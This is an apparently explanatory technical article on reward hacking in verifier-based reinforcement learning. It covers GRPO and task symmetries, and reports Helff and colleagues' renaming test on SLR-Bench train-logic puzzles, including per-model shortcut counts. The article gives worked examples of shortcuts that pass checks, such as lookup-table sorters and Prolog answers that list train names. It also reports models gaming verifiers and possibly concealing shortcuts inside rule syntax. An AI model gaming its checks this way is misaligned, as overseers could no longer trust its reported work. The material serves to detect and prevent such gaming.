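# Enforcing task symmetries in reward signals to suppress spurious strategies

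## Spurious strategies, verifiers and symmetries

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward scores its actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Since 2024, developers have relied on a form of reinforcement learning that trains language models using rewards from an automatic check of each answer. A model can learn to pass this check without doing the task it is meant to verify. Such behaviour is called a spurious strategy, or shortcut.

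One remedy is to enforce the task's symmetries, which are changes that should make no difference to a real solution, such as renaming the objects in a puzzle or swapping the order of two candidate answers. The designer lists these changes and rewards only behaviour that still succeeds under them. It is an open question when such a check removes spurious strategies and when it only replaces them with another shortcut that also succeeds under the listed changes.

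### Policy, reward and verifier

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. In its first example, a thermostat, the state is the room temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many episodes it settles on a policy like "on below 70, off otherwise". Some algorithms also train a value function, which estimates the future reward from a given state.

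For a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the model itself. The whole answer usually receives a single reward, which doesn't show which part of the answer led to that reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that reward comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier is the program or model that checks an output and returns the reward, usually 1 or 0.

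*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes three kinds of verifier: answer checkers, which extract a final answer and match it against a reference; execution-based checkers, which run a program on unit tests or a proof through a proof checker; and model-based verifiers, which use another language model to judge the answer. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used rules to check boxed final answers in mathematics, and a compiler and test cases to check code. The developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training. Rules are harder to exploit than a learned judge, but they check only the properties that someone has specified.

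### Four answers scored by hand

The training algorithm that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a learned value function as a baseline, typically a network about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so that each answer gets an advantage

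A = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and shows three example lists: [3, 1, 2], [9, 4, 7] and [5, 8, 6]. The verifier runs each program on those lists and returns 1 if all the outputs are right. The policy writes four programs, and the group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5.

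| Program | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Stores the right outputs for the three lists and looks them up | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Sorts in descending order | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Crashes | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

GRPO then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To limit the change, it clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, which removes the benefit of moving that probability far in a single update. It also adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference model.

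The update reinforces the real sorter and the lookup table equally, so if the policy writes lookup tables more often than sorters, lookup tables receive more reinforcement in total. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. They also note that a group whose rewards are all equal gives no gradient. Once every program in the group is a lookup table, each earns 1, every advantage is 0, and this prompt no longer changes the policy.

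### What makes a strategy spurious

A strategy is spurious when the verifier accepts it but the person who wrote the task would reject it. This definition depends on a person's judgement, and probably has to. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a toy dataset of pictures in which stars always appear in two corners of the frame and moons in the other two. A classifier can separate them by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, and all three rules fit the data. They write that the choice of intended solution lies "in the eye of the beholder". Distinguishing between the rules would require pictures that break the pattern, such as a star in a moon's corner, rather than more pictures of the same kind.

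Other definitions try not to rely on the author's judgement. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, give a causal definition, in which a feature is spurious if intervening on it would not change whether the label applies. For example, a film's genre may predict whether its review is favourable, but changing the genre does not make the review favourable. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, offer a test that a machine can run. An output is a reward shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on a copy with the objects renamed. This test is precise but narrower than the author's judgement, because it covers only the shortcuts that renaming exposes.

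*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) adds the condition that the best reward available by breaking the task's rules is strictly higher than the best reward within them. Its training tasks have a legitimate solution, but a policy must break the rules to maximize reward. The sorting example shows that a policy can also learn a shortcut that earns the same reward as the legitimate solution, if it finds the shortcut more often.

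The lookup table is also a false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepts, but not every false positive feeds a spurious strategy. Gupta and Joshi consider a verifier whose mistakes depend only on whether the answer is really right. It accepts wrong answers at one fixed rate (FP) and rejects right ones at another (FN). The average reward is then

FP + (1 − FP − FN) × the intended reward.

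Subtracting the group mean removes the constant FP and leaves the intended signal multiplied by 1 − FP − FN. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.) With FP at 0.1 and FN at 0.2, the signal shrinks to 0.7 of its original size but keeps its direction. A spurious strategy breaks the assumption that FP is constant, because its false positives depend on a feature of the answer that the policy can learn to produce. These false positives are rare at first and become common because training rewards them. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls.

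### Transformations, groups and orbits

A transformation is a rule that changes one version of a thing into another, such as rotating a photograph by 90 degrees. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group because doing one after another always gives a rotation in the set, the 0-degree rotation changes nothing, each rotation has an inverse that undoes it, and in a sequence of three rotations it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The orbit of the photograph is the set of all images the group can change it into. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses the example of the Mona Lisa, whose orbit is four rotated copies of the painting.

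Now ask who is in the photograph. The answer is the same for every copy. Writing x for the photograph, g for a turn and f for the function that gives the answer, this is invariance:

f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group.

Ask instead which way the top of the head points. A quarter turn clockwise moves the answer from "up" to "right". The answer changes in step with the picture, which is equivariance:

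f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in the group.

The transformation g rotates a photograph when it acts on the input and a direction when it acts on the output. Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged.

A correct sorting program satisfies both equations. Shuffling the input list leaves the output unchanged, and adding 10 to every input number adds 10 to every output number. Shuffling and adding 10 are both task symmetries, which are changes to a task under which a correct solution stays correct or changes in a known way. A list of three different numbers has an orbit of six lists under shuffling, and an infinite orbit if the group also includes adding constants.

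A transformation can be a symmetry of one task but not of another. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example that a tissue slide image can be flipped without affecting the task, since the sample may lie either way up under the microscope, whereas flipping a road sign can change its meaning. A symmetry is useful in a reward only if applying it leaves real solutions correct and disrupts the shortcut.

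*Geometric Deep Learning* distinguishes symmetries in the strict sense, which map an object onto itself, from isomorphisms, which map it onto a different object with the same structure, as when 0, 1, 2 become a, b, c. Renaming the objects in a puzzle produces an isomorphic puzzle, which is why checking one output on a renamed copy of its task is called isomorphic verification. Edits to ordinary prose rarely form a group, because a paraphrase has no exact inverse, but the equations still apply to each edit individually.

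Neither equation requires the output to be correct. A program that returns an empty list for every input is invariant under shuffling. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about statistics, where a predictor that uses no features is invariant but predicts badly. A reward for invariance therefore needs to be combined with a reward for correctness.

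### Where to enforce a symmetry

A designer can apply a symmetry at four places in training, and they differ in cost and in the kind of task they suit.

1. On one output, checked again. The model answers once, and the verifier checks that answer on the original task and on a transformed copy. This is what Helff and colleagues do with logical rules about trains. It costs an extra run of the verifier and nothing more from the model, but the output has to be something that makes sense on another copy, such as a rule or a program. A bare "42" or "option B" does not qualify.
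2. On the model's answers to several versions of a task. The model answers both x and gx, and a paired reward depends on whether the two answers are related as they should be. This suits short answers and takes at least twice the sampling.
3. On a learned reward model. Here the shortcut begins in the judge, which may favour long answers or whichever answer comes first, and the policy picks it up from there. The aim is a judge whose score stays put when an irrelevant attribute changes. DeepSeek-AI took a simple step of this kind when preparing preference data for its helpfulness reward model: it asked a language model to compare each pair of responses four times, assigned the labels A and B at random each time, and averaged the verdicts.
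4. On the policy or value function. The designer leaves the reward alone and constrains the network, through its architecture or an extra term in its training loss. The policy should then give a transformed action in a transformed state the same probability as the original action in the original state, π(ga | gs) = π(a | s), and the value function should satisfy V(gs) = V(s). If the architecture guarantees the equation exactly, the policy cannot express a strategy that violates it.

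The methods behind these techniques were developed for prediction from a fixed set of data. Arjovsky and colleagues invented invariant risk minimization to find correlations that stay stable across training environments (subsets of the data collected under different conditions), so that a predictor would also work in new ones. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to rely less on spurious patterns by having people edit texts just enough to change the correct label. Cohen and Welling built equivariance into the layers of image networks so that the networks would need fewer training examples. In reinforcement learning, however, a policy produces its own outputs, and training reinforces any that happen to exploit a gap in the check, so a method's success in prediction is weak evidence that it will work in a reward.

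### Removing a shortcut or moving it

Suppose the verifier in the sorting task also runs each program on shuffled copies of the three lists. The lookup table fails because it stored the lists in their original order. The group's rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The real sorter's advantage rises from 1 to 1.73, and the lookup table's falls from 1 to −0.58, so training now makes the lookup table less likely.

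A different table still passes the shuffled lists because it identifies each list by its largest number, which shuffling does not change. In this table, 3 means "1, 2, 3", 9 means "4, 7, 9" and 8 means "5, 6, 8". Adding 10 to every number defeats it, but a third program passes both the shuffled and the shifted lists. That program subtracts the smallest number from each entry, looks up the sum of the results (3, 8 or 4 for the three lists), and adds the smallest number back to the stored pattern. In general, a shortcut survives if it relies only on quantities that the listed changes do not change.

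By this stage, a program that cheats is harder to write than one that sorts correctly. The designer hopes the policy will therefore sample correct programs, but the equations do not guarantee it. A drawback of the stricter check is that if no program in a group passes it, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Someone who can generate fresh lists and sort them doesn't need symmetries, since all three tables would fail on new random lists. Symmetries are worth the effort where new tasks with known answers are scarce, because they turn one such task into many. They can also be used to measure reward hacking. Helff and colleagues define the hacking gap as the reward under the training check minus the reward under a stricter check. If the stricter check uses shuffled lists, the table that looks up its answer by the largest number has a hacking gap of zero.

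## Choosing which symmetries to enforce

In the sorting task, shuffling the lists exposed one lookup table and missed another. How well a symmetry check works depends mostly on which changes the designer puts into it. A candidate change should pass two tests:

- The solution test: every correct solution still succeeds after the change.
- The shortcut test: the suspected shortcut does not.

The table below applies both tests to four changes to the sorting task. One program sorts correctly, one looks up its output by the largest number in the list, and one always returns an empty list.

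| Change to the list | Expected change in the output | Sorter | Table keyed on the largest number | Always an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle it | None | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Add 10 to every number | Every number rises by 10 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Square every number | Squares of the old output | Passes, but can fail if some numbers are negative | Fails | Passes |
| Append the number 100 | 100 appears at the end | Passes if no number exceeds 100 | Fails | Fails |

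Squaring catches the lookup table, but a designer who applied it to lists with negative numbers would reject correct programs. A change that fails the shortcut test for one shortcut may be the right one for a different shortcut that appears later.

### Constant answers survive every invariance check

The empty list is one case of a general problem: a policy that gives the same answer to every task satisfies every invariance. If h(x) = c for every task x, then h(gx) = c = h(x) for any change g, so adding more invariances doesn't help. When a change leaves the true answer the same, a real solution must be invariant to it, but invariance is never sufficient.

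Policies drift towards constant answers when the reward depends only on agreement. In test-time reinforcement learning, which needs no reference answers, the model samples a group of answers to each problem and is rewarded for those that match the majority. This is the simplest agreement check, since it compares answers to the same, unmodified problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several small models with this reward. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved for a while and then collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output that maximized agreement. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining made lasting gains.

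*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) traces such collapses to the reward, which reinforces the answers that are already most probable under the policy. It also proves that exploration which treats all answers alike keeps their probabilities in the same order. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer more probable than a wrong majority answer.

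Rewarding correctness solves this where reference answers exist. Where they are scarce, the designer can also check how the model responds to input changes that should alter the answer in a known way. These checks catch many strategies that ignore the input. For example, if a word problem asks for the total cost of some items and the designer adds a $10 delivery fee, the correct total rises by $10, so a strategy that always gives the same total fails the check.

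The change has to alter the answer that a policy would give if it ignored the input. A constant answer c satisfies the equivariance equation whenever gc = c, meaning that the change leaves c the same. For example, doubling every price should double the total, but a policy that always answers 0 passes because twice 0 is 0. Adding 10 to every entry also has no effect when the list is empty.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, faced the same difficulty in a more realistic setting. Language models can turn a written planning problem into a mathematical program, which a solver then uses to find the cheapest or most profitable plan. The role of each number in the text, such as a capacity or a cost, determines how the optimum may respond when that number changes. For example, raising a capacity can never make the best plan worse. But a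 program with a hard-coded capacity also passes this check, because its optimum stays the same when the stated capacity changes. To catch such programs, Li and Hai set the capacity to zero and require that no feasible plan remains.

That requirement also has to pass the solution test. An earlier method shrank a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flagged any program whose optimum moved by less than 5%. In Li and Hai's comparison, it flagged 54.9% of the correct programs, because a plan with capacity to spare may not change. Li and Hai apply their zero-capacity check only after confirming, on a trusted statement of the problem, that zero capacity rules out every plan. Their full set of checks flagged none of the correct programs and detected 56.1% of the core errors they had planted, so a program that passes may still be wrong.

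### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetries

Many changes are symmetries of some tasks in a dataset and not of others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, give definitions that apply to one task and one change at a time. Write p(x) for how often the task x occurs and f(x) for its true answer. For a task x that does occur, a model constrained to respect the change g has

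- correct equivariance at x if gx also occurs and f(gx) = g f(x);
- incorrect equivariance at x if gx also occurs but f(gx) ≠ g f(x);
- extrinsic equivariance at x if gx never occurs.

Their example is a digit classifier that must give the same label to an image and its 180-degree rotation. This constraint is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 after the rotation. It is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9 and needs a different label. It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 matches nothing in the data and so has no true label for the constraint to contradict.

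### The cost of an incorrect symmetry

An invariant classifier has to give one label to a whole orbit. Whichever label y it picks, it errs on the members of the orbit whose true label is something else. The best it can do is pick the label with the most probability behind it. Wang and colleagues call the error that remains the total dissent of the orbit:

k(Gx) = min over y of Σ p(z) · 1[f(z) ≠ y], summed over all z in the orbit of x.

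The bracket is 1 when the true label differs from y and 0 otherwise. Every task belongs to exactly one orbit, so the total dissent across orbits is a lower bound on the error of any invariant classifier. A sufficiently flexible classifier can reach the bound by choosing the majority label in each orbit.

The paper's smallest example has four points and a group with one non-trivial element, which swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The points x₀ and x₁ have different labels and occur with probability 0.3 and 0.4. The points x₂ and x₃ share a label and make up the remaining 0.3. An invariant classifier must give x₀ and x₁ the same label. Choosing x₀'s label gives an error of 0.4 and choosing x₁'s gives 0.3, so the total dissent in this orbit is the smaller value, 0.3. The total dissent in the orbit {x₂, x₃} is 0, so no invariant classifier can have an error rate below 0.3.

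Suppose the same symmetry is built into a reward, so that the policy gets 1 when its answer to the sampled point is right and its answer to the swapped point is the same. A policy that is right on all four points gives different answers to x₀ and x₁, so it gets nothing on either and averages 0.3. A policy that gives x₁'s label to both is wrong on x₀, but it gets full reward on the other three points and averages 0.7. The worse policy gets more than twice the reward, so training will move towards it. Rejecting correct answers at random only shrinks the training signal, but these rejections fall on the same tasks every time and reverse its direction. If training also uses a value function, the error can spread from those states to others.

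In experiments, error rates came close to the bound. Wang and colleagues trained a network to ignore all eight rotations and reflections of a square, and tested it on printed digits. If a rotated 6 is identical to a 9, such a network's accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The network scored 92.5%, against 96.6% for an ordinary one. Nearly all of the loss was on 6s and 9s, where accuracy was 63% and 76%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network beat the bound because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts.

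In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) prefer to treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look similar, and point out that classifiers can tell them apart with high accuracy. On that view, the half turn isn't an incorrect symmetry. The disagreement is about whether a turned 6 counts as an image that occurs in the data, which depends on how finely one distinguishes images. The half turn is likely to cause trouble for a designer on either view.

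The problem may also affect cases the designer did not expect. On handwritten digits, the network's accuracy on 2s fell to 91.8%, from 98.6% for the ordinary network, because some handwritten 2s resemble 5s when flipped. A designer who considered only 6 and 9 would have missed this.

When answers are numbers rather than labels, the corresponding bound on the squared error is the average variance of the true answer within an orbit, with each orbit weighted by how often it occurs.

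### When transformed tasks never occur

The bound does not cover extrinsic symmetries, and the evidence on them is mixed. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) found that enforcing them helped. The workspace in its robot tasks had rotational symmetry, but the camera viewed it at an angle, so a rotated image was not one the camera could take. Policies constrained to respect image rotations still outperformed unconstrained ones on five manipulation tasks. In a supervised task, in which a network estimated how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures, the constraint helped most when training data was scarce.

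The same paper shows how easily an extrinsic symmetry can become an incorrect one. The experimenters randomly mirrored the camera image, so that mirrored images did occur but the correct action was still the original one. The constrained policy could then barely learn, while an ordinary network still learned a useful policy.

A year later, Wang, Zhu and colleagues built tasks in which enforcing an extrinsic symmetry hurt performance. In one, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right on a table whose two sides were different shades of grey. A policy constrained to treat mirror images alike could tell left from right only by learning which shade was on which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an unconstrained network.

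Lawrence and colleagues propose predicting the outcome from how much a task's position within its orbit reveals about the answer. In ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, most objects stand in a conventional orientation, and orientation alone predicts the category better than chance. Training on randomly rotated copies cut accuracy on the original test set from 78% to 62%. In QM9, a collection of small molecules, orientations are also highly conventional, but they are almost useless for predicting the chemical properties in question. Random rotation helped or did no significant harm for nearly every property.

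Reward designers should interpret these results carefully, because they measure harm as lost accuracy on data like the training data, where a shortcut also raises accuracy. For example, if the better of two candidate answers usually comes first, a judge that must ignore order will score worse on that data even though the constraint is working as intended. The loss of accuracy shows that the change removed an informative cue. Only the task specification can determine whether a real solution may use that cue, as the robot was allowed to distinguish left from right.

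### From specification to check

Software engineers have long faced a version of this problem in metamorphic testing, where they check a program whose correct output is unknown by running it on related inputs and checking a relation between the outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines such a relation as a necessary property of the intended function, so a violation indicates a fault. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". This relation holds if the labels are positive, neutral and negative, but it would fail if the classifier predicted star ratings, even though the sentences are the same. The choice of symmetries should therefore start from the specification, which defines what counts as an answer, rather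 than from a list of edits that look harmless.

Li and Hai derive each test from the role that the specification gives to a number, so misreading a role can produce a wrong test. When a language model extracted the roles, the tests also flagged some programs that gave the right optimal value. Only 23.2% of those flags came from real structural defects, and most of the others arose because the extraction step had assigned some numbers the wrong role. Someone should check the extracted specification before a reward depends on it.

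The next step is to write down the suspected shortcut, preferably as a program or prompt that can be run through the check. If that isn't possible, the designer can list what the shortcut uses (the position of an option, the length of an answer, the largest number in a list) and choose a change that alters at least one of them. Lawrence and colleagues' measurement can also help find shortcuts, because if a small model can predict the right answer from the option's position alone, the policy can too.

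Writing the error down matters because different changes expose different errors. Li and Hai prove that a program that consistently misreads one coefficient by a constant factor, such as by reading dollars as cents, can pass every test that varies a single number. Swapping all the numbers that belong to two interchangeable items, such as two kinds of truck, can expose this error.

The designer can then run the solution test on outputs already known to be correct, ideally from several sources and in several styles. The designer needs to explain every rejection. If the test rejects none of 300 such outputs, the true rejection rate on similar tasks is probably below about 1%, which may still be too high if the rejections all fall on one type of task.

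When a check wrongly reports a violation in an ordinary-language task, the most likely cause is a faulty edit to the input. This was the most common cause of false alarms in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which manually reviewed 967 violations, sampled evenly across models, tasks and relations, and found that only 62% were real faults in the model. Other false alarms came from comparing answers too strictly. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a check that requires identical wording will penalize a model that answers "singer" one time and "author" the other. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing logical reasoning, similarly separates false reports into edits whose wording drifted from the intended logic and outputs that the test software parsed wrongly. Counting the two separately is useful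 because they need different fixes.

The failure rate also depends heavily on the kind of edit. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), human reviewers judged whether edited texts were fluent and kept their original label. They approved 74.1% of the texts when a language model had removed material, but only 41.3% when it had added material. Reviewers agreed with 94.7% of the edits that an automatic filter accepted.

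*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter filter for tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. A separate language model checks that the edit changed exactly one part of the task, that the goal is the same, that at least one route to success remains and that the edited task still runs. If the benchmark has its own validators, those run too. An edit that fails any check is regenerated.

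A change that fails the solution test on some tasks may still be worth keeping for the others. Squaring the numbers is a sound check for lists without negatives, and a half turn is a sound check for 0s and 8s. Software should be able to verify the condition for using a check before the check runs, as with Li and Hai's zero-capacity test. The number of tasks the condition excludes is also worth recording, because the shortcut still earns reward on all of them.

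The designer can sometimes repair a check, rather than restrict it, by stating how the correct answer should change. For a half turn, a check that swaps the labels 6 and 9 is better than one that expects the label to stay the same. Xu and colleagues do something similar when an edit deletes information that an agent needs. In one case, they remove a figure required for a calculation about a company acquisition. The correct final answer stays the same, but the agent must ask for the missing figure before answering, so an agent that guesses fails.

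### Discovering symmetries from data

Enforcing a symmetry requires someone to think of it first, and several research groups have tried to find symmetries automatically. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) surveys earlier attempts. Some learn the transformations by adversarial training, some extract them from a trained network, and some learn them together with the predictor. The paper's own method also learns them together with the predictor, and adds an explicit description of the symmetry it finds.

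Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, give a procedure with a guarantee. The designer supplies a large finite group of candidate changes, and the true symmetries form some unknown subgroup of it. The procedure then

1. draws a change g at random from the group;
2. fits one predictor to labelled data without constraints, and a second that must be invariant under g;
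3. compares their errors on held-out data, and keeps g if the constraint has not raised the error by more than a small threshold.

After enough draws, the surviving changes generate the whole subgroup with high probability if the subgroup is a large enough fraction of the original group. The procedure never has to enumerate all the subgroups, and its running time is polynomial in the amount of data, the data's dimension and the logarithm of the group's size.

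The guarantee depends on assumptions that a reward designer often can't make. The true function must not be nearly invariant under several subgroups, or the data won't be enough to identify the right one. The inputs must be spread over the whole domain, so that transformed inputs are about as likely as the originals. The labels must equal the true answer plus noise that averages to zero.

Collections of prompts rarely satisfy the condition on inputs, so the procedure can accept a false symmetry or reject a true one. For example, if a set of digit images contains 6s but no 9s, forcing a classifier to ignore half turns does not hurt its performance on held-out images from the same set. The comparison would therefore keep the half turn, and the mistake would show up only when the classifier was given a 9. The opposite error can occur when the better answer always comes first in a set of answer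 pairs. A predictor that must respond correctly to swapping the answers can't use their order, so it will probably do worse on held-out pairs, and the comparison would reject a true symmetry of the task.

Lawrence and colleagues offer an easy way to check whether a dataset has this problem. They apply random changes to half of the examples and train a classifier to tell the changed half from the unchanged half. If the data is symmetric, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy. They tried this on crystal structures written as text, where the order of the atoms should not matter. The classifier reached 95% because the files followed ordering conventions. Someone who looked for symmetries only in those files could easily conclude that order matters. The result also points to a risk in reward design, since a policy that can recognize the altered copies could learn to treat them differently from the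 originals.

The condition on labels fails when the labels come from the verifier the designer is trying to repair. The procedure would then find the symmetries of the verifier's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. For a judge that scores answers only by length, replacing every sentence with nonsense of the same length would qualify as a symmetry.

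## Checking the same output on a renamed task

A reward can safely require an answer to remain correct when the objects in a puzzle are renamed, because the names carry no information about the solution. In April 2026, Helff and colleagues used renaming to test for shortcuts. Their method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, checks the same answer on the original puzzle and on a renamed copy. They used it to count shortcuts in existing models, then trained one model with each check as the reward and compared the results.

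### A rule and a list of names

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a collection of logic tasks about trains. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that generates them. The program picks a hidden rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", then generates random trains and uses the rule to label each one eastbound or westbound. The model sees the labeled trains and has to write a rule in Prolog, a programming language for logic, that separates the two groups.

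The smallest example has two trains. The eastbound one, train0, has a red car, car0. The westbound one, train1, has a blue car, car1. A genuine solution is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

which means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The verifier adds this answer to the facts about the trains and checks that together they imply "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound train. This is extensional verification, because it considers only which trains the answer picks out. The rule passes, but so does

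`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

which only copies the labels from the prompt.

Isomorphic verification runs the same answer on a copy of the task with every object renamed. Here train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and their cars become c1 and c2. Colours and other attributes keep their names, since a genuine rule has to refer to them. The rule still works because t1 has a red car and t2 does not. The list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists, and implies nothing about t1.

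| Answer | Original trains | Renamed trains |
|---|---|---|
| A train with a red car is eastbound | Passes | Passes |
| train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | Passes | Fails |
| A train with a blue car is eastbound | Fails | Fails |

The test code published by the account lukashelff includes a trickier case, the answer "a train is eastbound if it is not westbound". It passes on the original trains because the verifier's facts include the westbound labels. Renaming the objects would not affect this answer, because it mentions none of them. It fails on the renamed copy only because "westbound" is undefined there. Prolog treats a statement it can't prove as false, so every train counts as eastbound, including the westbound ones. A designer who renames the objects but leaves the labels where an answer can read them would miss this shortcut.

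Partial credit can also undo some of the benefit of renaming. In *SLR*, Helff and colleagues define a partial score as the fraction of trains that the answer labels correctly. A list of old names matches no trains in the renamed copy, so it gets every eastbound train wrong and every westbound train right. The two groups are the same size, so the list scores 0.5, as does a rule that calls every train eastbound. If a designer wants to give partial credit, only scores above 0.5 should earn it.

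### How often models list names

Helff and colleagues tested each model once on 1,000 tasks, divided into four tiers of 250. The easiest tasks have two trains with one car each. The hardest have 32 trains with five or six cars each, and hidden rules with five conditions. The table shows how many answers in each tier passed on the original trains but failed on the renamed ones. The last column shows the percentage of hard tasks for which the model found a genuine rule.

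| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Genuine rules, hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
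| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano gave a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hard tasks. Across all the models in the paper, about 40 shortcuts came from the easier half of the levels and about 460 from the harder half. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of these roughly 500 shortcuts, so the overall trend depends heavily on one model, although GPT-5 mini also gave more shortcuts on the harder levels.

Some answers listed the eastbound trains. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote a rule that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several cars, each identified by name. Helff and colleagues think this suggests that training pushes models to conceal the shortcut as well as to use it. A simpler possible explanation is that the model put the names into a rule just to follow the format, since the SLR-Bench prompt requires an answer of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body". The prompt also asks for the shortest correct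 rule, so a long list of cars clearly breaks the instructions, but the verifier does not check length.

More reasoning doesn't always lead to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini's shortcut total rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high, and Helff and colleagues concluded that extra computation goes partly into finding ways around the verifier. But in the same laboratory's later figures, two other models' totals rise and then fall. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers 56 combinations of model and effort setting, shows GPT-5 nano going from 70 to 368 to 325, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, going from 4 to 57 to 11.

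A model may need some reasoning before it gives up on finding a rule, and with more reasoning it may sometimes find one. Between medium and high effort, GPT-5 nano found about 40 more genuine rules and gave 43 fewer shortcuts. It is unclear from these totals whether the same tasks switched from shortcuts to genuine rules.

### Whether RLVR is to blame

Helff and colleagues describe the shortcut as specific to models trained with RLVR. All the models they class as trained without RLVR scored zero. But Olmo-3 32B and Olmo-3 7B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also scored zero despite RLVR training, so RLVR alone does not produce the shortcut.

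Olmo-3.1 32B was trained like Olmo-3 32B but with a longer RLVR stage, and it gave 13 shortcuts while Olmo-3 32B gave none. If the two models were equally prone to shortcuts, all 13 would come from the same model only about once in 4,000 times, so the difference is probably real. But this compares only two models, and the newer one was also less accurate on the tasks, averaging 38.5% against 45%.

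The evidence from closed models is weaker, because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained them. RLVR in general also would not explain the pattern on AIML-TUDA's leaderboard, where OpenAI's models, including the open-weight ones, account for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts. Thirty of the 56 settings have no shortcuts, including Gemini 3 Flash (preview), which is almost as accurate as GPT-5 (80.8% versus 81.8%), and GPT-5.4 mini, a later OpenAI model. This looks more like the result of particular training tasks or verifiers than of RLVR itself, but outsiders can't check that.

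### Training with each verifier

The training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on SLR-Bench with the standard Olmo-3 RLVR setup. The only difference was the verifier that supplied the reward. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took roughly 48 hours on 64 H100 GPUs. The maximum reward was 10.

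In the run with extensional verification, the rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept climbing while the isomorphic reward levelled off. By the end, the hacking gap between them was about 3.5 points, which means about 35% of the answers were shortcuts if every accepted answer earned the full 10 points. In the run with isomorphic verification, the gap stayed near zero.

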